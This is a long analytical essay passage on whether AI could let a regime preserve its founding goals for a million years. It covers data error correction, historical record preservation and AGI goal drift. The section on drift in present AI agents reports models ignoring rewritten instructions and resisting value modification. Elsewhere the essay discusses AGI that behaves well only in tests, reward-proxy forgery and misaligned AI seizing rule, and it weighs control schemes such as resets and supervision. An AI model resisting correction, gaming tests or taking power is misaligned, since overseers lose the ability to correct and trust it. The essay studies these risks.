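Adding sites shrinks the second term but does not change the first. If c were 1 in 100,000, the regime's chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 22,000, whether it had ten sites or ten thousand.

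Finnveden and colleagues recognise this limit. They accept that small hardware faults cause independent errors but larger disturbances do not, and they conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy an institution with enough copies. When they discuss how much control such an institution would need, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that could not do worldwide damage in a more divided world might do so where power is centralised.

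Centralisation creates other common causes of failure. If every site runs the same AI system, they all share any flaw in its design, and the same input could trigger it everywhere. Having the copies vote on a decision would catch an error that affected a few of them at random, but not one they all shared. The regime could use several different designs, but it would then have to make sure that each interpreted the founding goals in the same way. A ruler who had kept the power to dissolve the regime could also someday choose to do so, ending it everywhere at once with a legitimate order.

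## Can a regime's goals be stored unchanged for a million years?

By copying its goals, a regime could protect them better than almost anything else it owned. It would have to rebuild a ruined power station, but a computer can compare copies of a file bit by bit and repair any differences. This protects only the stored record, however, and an AI system that kept learning might develop different goals even if the file it started from stayed intact.

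### What a regime would store

The simplest record of a regime's goals is a set of written rules. The American Constitution with all its amendments has fewer than 8,000 words and takes up about 50 kilobytes. A larger record would hold the weights of an AI system trained to interpret the rules. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the system responds. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

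The largest record would be an emulated human mind, a digital copy of someone's brain detailed enough to think as that person did. Nobody can make one yet. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so even ten bytes for each would come to a petabyte, a thousand times the size of the AI system.

Finnveden and colleagues think that a stored mind preserves more than a text does, because people can ask it new questions. Before sealing the file, the founders could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with the AI system. They could also store a lot of information about themselves, so that the system could work out what they would have thought about cases they never discussed. When a dispute arose later, the regime would start a fresh copy from the file, describe the dispute and ask for a ruling. Every copy would start in the same state, so nothing learned in one dispute would carry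 over to the next.

Suppose the founders banned weapons of mass destruction, and 40,000 years later someone built a machine that could make a continent infertile. Judges with only the written ban would have to decide whether it covered the machine, and their own views would probably influence their decision. The stored AI would answer from the founders' views, or at least from what it had learned of them in training. If the AI had misunderstood those views, storing it perfectly would preserve the misunderstanding.

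To use the weights, the regime would also have to keep the program that runs them, a design for a machine that can run the program, and enough of the founders' language to ask the AI questions.

### How error correction works

Error correction needs digital data. Each time someone copies an analog tape recording, the new copy adds small differences, and nothing in the recording shows which of its details are errors. A bit has only two possible values, so a slightly weakened 1 still reads as a 1, and copying restores it to full strength.

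Bits do sometimes flip, though. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what happens to a memory that nobody corrects. If a bit has a chance p of flipping each year, the chance that it is right after t years is

½ + ½(1 − 2p)^t.

If a stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping each year, it has a 57% chance of being correct after a thousand years. After 5,000 years it is no more reliable than a coin toss. Von Neumann called such a memory irrelevant rather than incorrect, because a memory that was always wrong would still be useful to anyone who reversed it.

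The simplest defence is to keep three copies. Once a year a computer compares them, takes the value that at least two share, and rewrites any copy that disagrees. An error becomes permanent only if two copies of the same bit flip between one repair and the next, which has a chance of about 3p², or 3 in a million a year. With a larger odd number of copies, N, more than half have to flip in the same year. The chance of that is approximately

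C(N, k) × p^k, where k = (N + 1)/2,

and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N.

A three-in-a-million chance of error is too high, because the terabyte has 8 trillion bits and would be repaired a million times in a million years, which makes 8 billion billion votes that could go wrong.

| Copies | Wrong bits expected after a million years | Chance of a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
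| 3 | 4 trillion (half of them) | none |
| 5 | 80 billion | none |
| 9 | 1 million | none |
| 13 | 14 | 1 in a million |
| 15 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 17 | 0.0002 | 99.98% |

With three copies, 24 million bits would go wrong in the first year, and the file would eventually become noise. Seventeen copies would almost certainly preserve it without error. Repairs matter as much as the number of copies, because even seventeen copies would turn to noise within several thousand years without them. Eleven copies repaired monthly would have a 98% chance of preserving the file perfectly.

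Repetition is also wasteful, because making errors ever rarer takes ever more copies. Claude Shannon proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that other codes can avoid this. His noisy-channel theorem applies to anything that carries a message and may garble it, including a disk that someone writes in January and reads in December. Every such channel has a capacity, measured as a rate of information. A suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone likes at rates below the capacity, but no code can do so at rates above it.

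For example, if 1 bit in 100 arrives wrong, the capacity is about 92% of the raw rate. If 1 in 1,000 does, it is nearly 99%. At the lower error rate, a long file would in principle need little more than 1% extra space to survive each year's random errors, compared with 1,600% for seventeen full copies. Shannon's proof shows, by averaging over a huge collection of random codes, that at least one must be good enough, but it does not supply that code. Engineers have since found practical codes that come close to the limit, according to Finnveden and colleagues.

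The computers that compare and repair the copies make mistakes as well. Von Neumann's remedy was to run the same calculation on three machines and pass their answers to a component that takes the majority. If each machine errs with probability η and the voting component fails with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With machines that err 1 time in 100 and a voter that fails 1 time in 1,000, the result is wrong about 1.3 times in 1,000. Further rounds bring this close to 1 in 1,000 but no lower, because the last voter can always fail. If voters fail 1 time in 6 or more, the method stops working. To get past the limit set by the last voter, von Neumann sent each signal along a bundle of many lines and read the result from a large majority of them, so that no single component could decide the result alone. The extra work is manageable, since a calculation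 with w steps needs a number of steps proportional to w log w once it includes the corrections.

Gács (1986) stated the general rule for computers built from unreliable parts: stored information decays, so something must actively maintain it.

For a much longer period, Finnveden and colleagues refer readers to a calculation about keeping a petabyte for a billion years. It uses an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day, far below the rate in the terabyte example. With five copies of every bit and daily repair, the chance of no error in a billion years is 99.99%. The calculation also allows for larger accidents by assuming five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day and restored within a day if it does. The chance that at least one site is always intact is 99.96%. This takes 25 petabytes of storage for each petabyte of data,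 which is trivial for a few crucial files.

That result assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. A hard drive left on a shelf slowly loses its magnetism, and no error-correcting code can restore a file once every bit has faded.

### When the copies fail together

All these figures depend on the copies failing independently. Von Neumann conceded that dependent faults would be much more realistic, but assumed independence for convenience. Drives in data centres sometimes fail in groups. Han, Lee and colleagues analysed nearly a million solid-state drives at the Chinese company Alibaba in *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in Production SSD-Based Data Centers* (2021). About 13% of failures belonged to a group within one server and 18% to a group within one rack, and some drives failed within a minute of each other.

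In *Correlated Failures* (2021), David Rosenthal, an engineer who worked on digital preservation at Stanford University's libraries, reviewed simulations of several ways to protect data. Keeping three copies prevented any loss when failures were independent, but left a 10.1% chance of losing data under the failure patterns from Alibaba. Waiting for several failures before starting repairs increased the risk, because one failure was often soon followed by more.

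A regime could overcome moderate correlation by making more copies. Suppose that once one copy of a bit flips, every other copy becomes ten times more likely to flip that year. In the terabyte example, the expected number of errors with seventeen copies would rise from 0.0002 to about 20,000. Using twenty-seven copies would bring the chance of a perfect record back up to 99.8%. But extra copies would not protect against a common-cause failure, such as a software update that ruined every copy.

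Much damage also stays hidden until someone reads the file. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues calculated the risk of data loss for a pair of disks holding the same data. If nobody looked for hidden faults, the chance of losing data within 50 years was 79%. Checking three times a year cut this to 0.8%. With the same checks, the chance rose to 7.8% if one fault made the next ten times as likely.

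Repair can itself damage every copy, because the repair program has permission to overwrite them all. If one central program settled all the votes in the terabyte example, it would need an error rate of no more than one in 800 billion billion decisions to give the record a 99% chance of staying perfect. It would be safer for each site to compare the copies and repair only its own. An isolated mistake would then damage one copy, and the next year's vote would correct it. But a bug common to all the repair programs could still damage every copy. *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2010) describes a study of the methods disk arrays used to protect data, which found that every method had flaws that could lead to data loss. Operator error is another danger, and reportedly caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over twenty years.

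Error correction can spread deliberate tampering. If someone altered the same passage in nine of seventeen copies, the next repair would treat the eight unaltered copies as damaged and overwrite them with the forgery. A regime could make this harder by giving each site its own staff, with no power to change the copies elsewhere. It could also carve in stone a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered it. The regime could then identify a single unaltered copy among any number of forgeries, at least until someone learned to make a forgery with the same fingerprint. Even so, whoever had the authority to declare a new version official could change the goals without forging anything.

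Keeping copies at distant sites guards against fires, floods and earthquakes. Finnveden and colleagues argue that damage on this scale is easy to notice, so a regime could replace lost copies one at a time. Still, sites can depend on each other in ways that their locations don't reveal. Baker and colleagues recount that when a New York data centre was destroyed on 11 September 2001, a backup across the river took over as planned. But staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually stopped too.

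### Can anyone check that the record is safe enough?

Rosenthal measures storage reliability by a bit's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped. The half-life must be 800 million billion years, about 60 million times the age of the universe, to give a petabyte an even chance of staying intact for a century. Giving a terabyte the same chance over a million years requires a half-life ten times as long.

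Nobody can directly test whether data will survive that long. Rosenthal imagines watching a thousand one-petabyte storage systems for a year. If they barely met the required reliability, only five would show a single flipped bit, and the equipment checking them would have to be almost perfect. Manufacturers therefore rely on models, which usually assume that failures are independent and the software has no faults. Rosenthal concludes that preserving bits is an unsolvable problem in the sense that no feasible experiment could confirm a solution in time to be useful.

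In the available measurements, storage systems also fell far short of his standard. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, researchers wrote about 97 petabytes to a range of storage systems over six months and checked them afterwards. Slightly more than one byte in a billion had changed permanently, with no error recorded. Reaching the petabyte-for-a-century standard would take at least a billionfold improvement. A separate study of 1.5 million drives found over 400,000 cases of silent corruption in 41 months. These figures come from storage systems of the 2000s that cost far less than a regime might spend on its founding file, but they show that real losses can far exceed what manufacturers predict.

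A regime could check its copies in a way that Rosenthal's experiment can't, by counting near misses. In the terabyte example with seventeen independent copies, about 19,000 bits a year should have exactly four wrong copies, about 50 should have five, and one should have six roughly once a decade. If bits with six wrong copies turned up every week, the keepers would know that the copies were not independent long before a majority failed. Counting near misses would detect correlations that build up gradually, but would give no warning of a software bug that had never been triggered.

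Rosenthal also sets a standard of perfect preservation, which a regime may not need. A constitution with one wrong letter is still readable. An AI system with a few altered weights would usually behave as before, although flipping the wrong bit can turn a small weight into an enormous one.

### Records that lasted untouched

Information has survived for long periods either because it lay undisturbed in a durable material or because people or other living things kept copying it. Rosenthal and Rosenthal (2012) contrast paper, which survives neglect well, with digital data, which needs constant care and therefore constant funding.

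Clay survives neglect even better. Scribes in Mesopotamia began writing on it more than 5,000 years ago, and hundreds of thousands of their tablets survive. When invaders burned Nineveh in 612 BCE, the fire baked and hardened many of the tablets in the palace library. Chinese diviners and astronomers of the Shang dynasty wrote on bone and tortoise shell. Baker and colleagues describe how, some 3,200 years later, researchers used eclipse records from these oracle bones to work out that the Earth's rotation had drifted by about seven hours. From this drift, the researchers estimated the viscosity of the mantle.

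Both cases involve heavy selection. Archaeologists study the tablets that survived, and nobody can count those that crumbled. Historians can learn a lot from a library even if only 1% of it survives, but a regime that needed one particular document would probably have lost it.

Some modern storage methods are designed to last at least a thousand years. In 2020 the software company GitHub placed 21 terabytes of code on film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic, where it expects the film to last a thousand years. Microsoft's Project Silica uses lasers to write data inside glass and projects a life of more than 10,000 years. A group at the University of Southampton estimated that its glass discs would last 13.8 billion years at 190°C. Engineers get such numbers by heating samples for a short time and extrapolating from how fast the marks fade. These tests are reasonable evidence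 about the chemistry of the glass, but they don't account for theft, burial under a glacier, or the possibility that nobody will still have a machine that can read the disc.

Planners of nuclear waste sites have also had to think about the reader. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico needs markers that will warn people away for 10,000 years, a hundredth of a million years. In the early 1990s, panels of experts proposed fields of huge stone spikes, pictures of frightened faces and inscriptions in several languages. The permanent markers have not been built yet, so the proposals show how hard the designers thought the task was, but not what works. Earlier, in 1984, the linguist Thomas Sebeok recommended that each generation restate the warning for the next in current language, with a self-selecting "atomic priesthood" making sure that this was done.

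### Records that people kept copying

The oldest verses of the Rigveda, a collection of Sanskrit hymns, date from around 1500 to 1200 BCE. Priests passed the hymns on by memory and used a form of error correction. Besides reciting each hymn normally, pupils learned its words in set patterns, one of which turns words 1, 2 and 3 into 1-2, 2-1, 1-2-3, 3-2-1, 1-2-3. A pupil who changed a word would have to make the same change each time the word was repeated, and the other reciters would hear any slip. The hymns kept a pitch accent that later Sanskrit lost, and linguists can confirm many of the accents from related words in ancient Greek. But in places the metre no longer fits the words, which suggests that some sounds had changed before the recitation rules fixed the text.

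Jewish scribes called Masoretes, who worked mainly between the seventh and tenth centuries CE, protected the text of the Hebrew Bible by recording the number of verses and words in each book and noting unusual spellings in the margins. The Dead Sea Scrolls later let scholars test how well the text had been preserved. A scroll of Isaiah from the second century BCE, about a thousand years older than the great medieval manuscripts, has broadly the same text, with many differences in spelling and some in wording. Other scrolls from the same caves differ more. Some fragments of Jeremiah match a version about an eighth shorter, which scholars had previously known mainly from a Greek translation.

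Earlier scribes chose one version of the Hebrew Bible from several, and the Masoretes then preserved it extremely well. Error correction in a computer likewise preserves whatever the record contained when the checking began. If a regime's founders argued for fifty years over the correct text of their goals, error correction would preserve only the version that won.

Neither tradition is more than about 3,500 years old. Only DNA has kept information for over a million years. In 2004, geneticists reported 481 stretches of at least 200 DNA letters that were identical in humans, mice and rats, whose last common ancestor lived more than 70 million years ago. Histone H4, a protein that helps package DNA, is even older. The cow and pea versions differ in only 2 of 102 building blocks after well over a billion years of separate evolution.

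DNA is not especially durable. The oldest DNA that researchers have sequenced is about 2 million years old. It came from frozen ground in Greenland and had broken into short fragments. The long-lived sequences lasted because organisms repaired and recopied them, and because animals and plants with a damaged version tended to die or leave fewer offspring.

A regime's goals would mostly lack that last check. A cell with a faulty histone works badly, but a government whose goals had changed could collect taxes and command its army as well as before. It might even work better if the new goals were easier to carry out. The regime would have to deliberately compare its goals with the original ones, since it could not rely on malfunctions to reveal a change.

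### Did the meaning survive?

The last known cuneiform tablet dates from the first century CE, and nobody could read the script again until the nineteenth century. The signs had survived, but scholars could recover their meaning only with outside help. They started from inscriptions that gave the same text in several languages, and used living relatives of two of them, Old Persian and Babylonian. Sumerian has no known relatives, but scholars could learn it from word lists and translations left by Babylonian scribes. Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, had no such aids, and scholars could not decipher it for more than a century after Arthur Evans excavated it.

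Careful copying does not guarantee understanding either. Indian priests could recite every syllable of the Vedic hymns, but by about the fifth century BCE some of the words had become obscure and the scholar Yaska was explaining them. He also had to answer a critic, Kautsa, who held that the hymns had no meaning at all. Translators of the Hebrew Bible still have to guess at some words that occur in it only once.

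Histone H4 shows the reverse, a function that survived although the symbols encoding it changed. Several DNA spellings can produce the same protein, and the spellings have changed a good deal while the protein has hardly changed. This kind of survival would be better for a regime but is much harder to check, because a computer can compare two files exactly while it has no equally simple way to compare what they mean.

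Finnveden and colleagues' proposal to store a mind partly addresses this problem, because a stored AI system could explain its own vocabulary to people who had forgotten it. But someone would first have to get it running. Baker and colleagues list lost formats, missing decryption keys and forgotten context among the threats to archives, and any of these can make an undamaged file useless. In December 2025, according to *A tape I cannot read*, Al Kossow of the Computer History Museum needed special equipment to recover a 1973 version of the Unix operating system from a magnetic tape. The tape was only about half a century old, and he had help from experts who already knew what they were looking for.

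A regime could avoid such gaps by running the stored AI system regularly, asking it the same test questions each time and comparing its answers with those it gave the founders. Whenever the regime adopted a new kind of computer, it could run the old and new versions side by side before retiring the old one. These tests would check the interpreter as well as the bits, but they would cover only the questions the founders had thought to ask.

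## Would AI systems keep pursuing the goals they were given?

In MacAskill's example, a global power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and expects it to do so indefinitely. Even if error correction keeps the founding file intact, the AGI may not enforce what the founders meant. Finnveden and colleagues consider it only "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid, and they are less confident of this than of their premises about storage and defence.

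The premise can fail because the founders never manage to give the AGI the goals they intended, or because the AGI starts with those goals but loses them as it learns about a changing world. Suppose, for example, that the constitution gives one party supreme power over every citizen forever.

### Giving an AI system the intended goals

The scheme in MacAskill's Forethought essay requires the AGI to have the goal of enforcing the constitution, as well as to understand it. Police and military robots bring disputes and unclear cases to the AGI, and they stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. A flaw in the AGI's goals would therefore affect all enforcement.

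Finnveden and colleagues call an AGI aligned if it pursues the institution's goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human would. It may make accidental mistakes, but it never acts with the aim of undermining the institution. A regime with spare copies of everything can survive many accidents, but a competent AGI that deliberately works against it and has access to all the copies is much more dangerous.

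Brain emulations copied from loyal people might not keep pursuing a regime's goals. Much of what people want is for themselves, so two copies of the same devoted minister could fight over which of them got to be happy or important. Emulations would also change their minds as people do. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AGI to arrive before emulations and to give its designers more control.

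"AGI and Lock-In" accepts that aligning AI could be very difficult, but argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. The institution would need only roughly human-level AI, so its staff would not have to judge plans far beyond their understanding. Without competitors, it could use slow and expensive systems and spend decades studying how they worked. It could also test them in simulated crises and perhaps read their reasoning directly, which rulers have never been able to do with human subordinates.

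The AGI's goals also would not have to match the founders' exactly. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a single imperfect hand-over to an AGI may preserve more than a long series of hand-overs between human generations. As a crude illustration, suppose we could measure how much of a set of goals survives each hand-over. If every human generation passed on 99.99%, about 2% would be left after the 40,000 generations in a million years. An AGI that captured only 90% of the founders' goals and then never changed would still have that 90%.

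Only an institution that is already dominant would have all these advantages, and it would first have to survive the arrival of AGI. If companies and governments deploy AGI widely before anyone knows how to align it, there may be no time to solve the problem afterwards. A regime that won supremacy by racing ahead in AI would have done so with the systems its engineers built most hastily. It would then have decades for careful testing, but it would depend on those same systems to do the testing and to keep order in the meantime.

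If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than humans are to return to ordinary politics, in which governments rise and fall. The human founders' regime would be over, but an AI system with goals nobody intended could use the same methods of storage, copying and surveillance to hold on to power. Doubts about alignment therefore weaken the case for a lasting human tyranny much more than the case for lasting rule of some kind.

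Today's developers have had neither the time nor the freedom from competition that the easier problem assumes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that is undetected. The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, training processes it designed to produce misaligned models, how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It says it could be wrong if the models have hidden abilities, if they recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their behaviour changes suddenly as they get larger.

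The evaluation organisation METR published a review of this argument in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one arose. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing.

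If AI systems pose little risk only because their abilities are limited, that should not reassure a regime, which would need systems able to run an army. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. A dominant institution might develop better methods in a century of trying, but present practice gives little reason to expect this.

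### Why perfect storage does not prevent drift

A program that learns is supposed to change. If an AGI adjusts its weights after a misleading experience and its goals shift as a result, no hardware error has occurred, so error correction will preserve the new goals as reliably as the old ones.

An AGI could learn anything about physics or politics without changing its goals if it stored them separately from its knowledge, for example in a formula that scored possible outcomes. The regime would then only have to guard the formula. Finnveden and colleagues think such a design may be possible but do not assume it is. Humans, the only example of general intelligence we have, seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. When someone learns a new way to think about crime, for example, it can be impossible to tell whether their beliefs or their values have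 changed.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that value systems are too complex and too implicit for anyone to write down as a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number. Organisms evolved many separate ways of telling good from bad, at different times and for different contexts, and no single calculation combines them. This argument covers evolved creatures and language models that learn values from human writing and feedback, so it does not show that engineers could never build a mind with separate goals. But it is a problem for a regime that wants its AGI to do "whatever the founders would have wanted", because the founders' values would also be too complex and implicit to write down.

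People's goals change when they are starving, as they grow older, and when those around them expect it. An AGI's goals need not change for these reasons. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured such changes because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and that designers who understood how training forms goals could build an AGI without these tendencies. New facts and arguments could still change its goals, but it would have to keep learning them, since an AGI that stopped learning would soon be unable to run a changing society.

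New facts can also undermine a goal by making its concepts unclear. The party in the example rules over every "citizen". Suppose that after 40,000 years some of the population are digital copies of people, some of the copies have merged, and others run for an hour and then stop. The founders never decided whether each of these counts as one citizen, several or none, and the AGI can't enforce the constitution without deciding.

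de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the general problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, and its goals refer to things in that model. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model in which the old goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

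De Blanc tried out a solution on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's method matches each new place with the old ones it most resembles, judging by what the agent sees there and where its moves lead, and then carries the values across:

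U_new(s) = Σ φ(o, s) × U_old(o).

Here U_old(o) is the value of old place o, and φ(o, s) is the probability that o is the counterpart of new place s. The new end places matched the old end places, and the new middle place matched each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The goal would have carried over less cleanly if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same matching would have given full value to the new second place and about half value to the new middle place, which did not exist when the programmer set the goal. A constitution made of concepts like "citizen" and "party" is probably closer to this case than to the goal of reaching the end of the corridor. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for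 large models. Even with five places, the search gave different answers from different starting points, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs.

An agent could avoid such crises if its goal referred only to its own inputs, because those inputs remain the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this solution because an input is only a proxy for what the designers care about. An AGI whose goal was to keep receiving reports that the party was in power could achieve that goal by forging the reports.

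### Drift in present AI agents

Experiments on drift in current systems use agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then came under pressure from news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as making more money, but didn't order it to change. The drift score compared the agent's purchases with those it made without pressure, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift). The researchers ran each version of the experiment 20 times.

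When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Adding a few sentences telling the agent that profit was its only goal removed most of the drift.

Agents had more trouble in a test that required them to pursue profit for a time, as a means to an end, and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it was sometimes slow to sell those it had bought for profit. All the agents were worse at selling their earlier purchases than at buying the right new shares.

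Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long block of meaningless text, the drift mostly disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. The drift returned when they filled the record with nonsensical replies from the agent. They treat this as only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

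*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation with newer models and ran each experiment ten times. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps with only small fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally increased the drift. Other models recognised the correct goal but failed to pursue it properly. In the longest version of the goal-switching test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

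Drift also interferes with deliberate corrections. When Menon and colleagues rewrote a profit-seeking agent's original instructions halfway through so that it had to reduce emissions, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. An agent's past behaviour can thus influence it more than its official instructions do. Arike and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment in which language models sometimes tried to stop others from modifying their values, without being instructed to. An AGI that protected its goals in this way would resist drift, but it would also resist correction if its founders had made a mistake.

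These experiments show that drift can have a specific cause, that better models can overcome one cause while remaining vulnerable to another, and that a system can state its goal correctly while acting against it. But they tested goals given in the agents' instructions, whereas a regime would presumably train its goals into the AGI's weights. Developers have also replaced all these models with more capable ones.

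The experiments are far too short to show what would happen over a million years. Each step stood for three months of trading, so 64 steps covered 16 simulated years, and a million years would take 4 million steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, each of which included ten steps of testing, or two and a half simulated years. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1.25% per run, or 0.5% per simulated year. That yearly limit is roughly the rate at which Arbesman's ancient empires collapsed, though a bad trade is not equivalent to the fall of a government.

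Developers can test software far more often than historians can observe an empire. If a regime ran a million copies of its AGI through 3,000 simulated crises each and no copy betrayed it, the regime could be 95% confident that the AGI would betray it in fewer than one in a billion similar crises. That estimate might not hold outside the tests, because the crises of year 600,000 may resemble nothing the testers invented, and an AGI that could recognise a simulation might behave well only in simulations.

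### Proposed remedies for drift

Finnveden and colleagues propose that the regime give most power to AI systems that have changed little since their last thorough test, because they do not assume that any single system would stay loyal forever. A robot that guards a gate doesn't need to remember last year, so the regime could reset it every night. But a system that does long research projects has to remember what it has learned. The regime could look for the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the necessary skill, test the result, and have other systems watch it. These supervisors would not need to understand every step of the research, as long as they could recognise and stop anything dangerous.

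The ordinary systems would only have to do what the constitution-enforcing AGI would recommend, and ask it when they were unsure, so they would not need their own interpretation of the constitution. Checking that they do this is easier than checking whether millions of robots each share a complicated set of values. It also prevents robots in different places from diverging and then fighting each other. The drawback is that everything depends on one interpreter. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using several, which would resolve their disagreements before announcing a ruling.

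Checking the working interpreter against a fresh copy of the original AGI works well for questions the founders could have understood. In the dispute over digital citizens, though, the fresh copy would know nothing about the previous 40,000 years. It would have to learn what the new beings were, how they lived and what had happened when earlier rulings included or excluded them. Someone would have to choose what to tell it, and that choice could determine its answer.

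The proposed safeguard is to start many copies and give each one the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and all of them could then compare their conclusions. If the conclusions depended on the order, the regime would know that something other than the founders' goals was deciding them. The regime could also give a copy that knew little an accurate summary of what a better-informed copy proposed to do, and ask whether this would break a rule that the founders never wanted broken.

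Finnveden and colleagues admit that leaving out crucial information can make almost any good decision sound terrible. They therefore suggest that the less-informed copy should overrule the other only if it is very sure. The right level of certainty is hard to set. If it is too low, the fresh copies will veto sensible adaptations to a world they don't understand, and if it is too high, they will approve real changes of goal that come with a good explanation.

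Menon and colleagues found that models that kept to their goals on their own departed from them when they took over a record full of another agent's mistakes. Fresh copies in the regime could face a similar risk, because they would learn about the world mostly from records kept by the systems they were supposed to check. The comparison isn't exact, since the experiment put the earlier agent's actions into the new model's own history, whereas a fresh copy acting as judge would read about them as someone else's. A regime could reduce the danger by giving the copy raw evidence and withholding earlier rulings, but raw evidence about a whole civilisation would take a long time to study, and the copy would become less fresh as it learned.

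A majority vote among copies corrects only random drift. Copies with the same weights can also drift together, since an argument that persuades one may well persuade them all.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that learning shifts the AGI's goals a little each year, and that the regime has lost its founding goals once the total shift reaches 1. If the yearly shifts are random, with a typical size of s, they partly cancel out, while shifts of size b in a constant direction add up:

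random drift after T years ≈ s√T; shared drift after T years = bT.

Over a million years, the regime could tolerate random shifts of about 1/1,000 a year, but constant shifts of only 1/1,000,000. Averaging the judgments of 100 copies every year, and carrying the average forward, would cut the random shifts to a tenth of their size but would not reduce the constant ones. Restarting from the founding copy each year would stop both kinds from accumulating, provided that the briefings used to update it on the past year's facts did not also pass on that year's shift.

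Supervision has a similar weakness if the supervisors are closely related to the systems they supervise. Anthropic had its own AI model, Claude, review the risk assessment and included the review in its report. Such a review can find errors of reasoning, but the reviewer might miss a flaw that Claude models share.

Resetting, copying and interrogating AI systems in this way might be seriously wrong if they were conscious. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem but set it aside, partly because they also want to know what an unscrupulous regime could do.

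The remedies also assume that the regime knows what counts as drift. Suppose every fresh copy concludes that digital people are citizens, however the regime briefs it. The copies may share an error, or the founders' goals may really imply this in the new world. Finnveden and colleagues say that which is true depends on the original goal. A cautious regime could decline to decide, choose a tolerable compromise and keep the troublesome question away from its AI systems, or even ban whole fields of inquiry.

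### Would reflection lead different regimes to the same values?

An AGI that thought about its constitution for long enough might conclude that one-party rule was wrong. Finnveden and colleagues think all institutions that pursued philosophy ambitiously might end up behaving very similarly, whatever goals they started with. This might happen if some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, as moral realism holds, and sufficiently careful minds would discover these truths and act on them. It might also happen if reflective agents had reason to compromise with others like them across a very large universe, even with those they could never meet. In either case, AI could stabilise many different sets of values only in institutions that refused to investigate some philosophical questions.

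Moral realism alone would not be enough to end the tyranny, because an AGI could discover that the constitution was unjust and still enforce it, just as a person can believe that eating meat is wrong and still eat it. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerely judging an act to be wrong must give someone some motive to avoid it. Even if it must for humans, designers might be able to build an AGI whose actions depended on the constitution and whose moral opinions affected only what it reported.

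Convergence would also require reflection, which a dictator can avoid. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people must defend their views. A global dictator would not have to defend their views or even hear opposing ones. MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may need new minds that start without a strong bias towards existing opinions, and a regime that designed its own citizens could prevent such minds from appearing.

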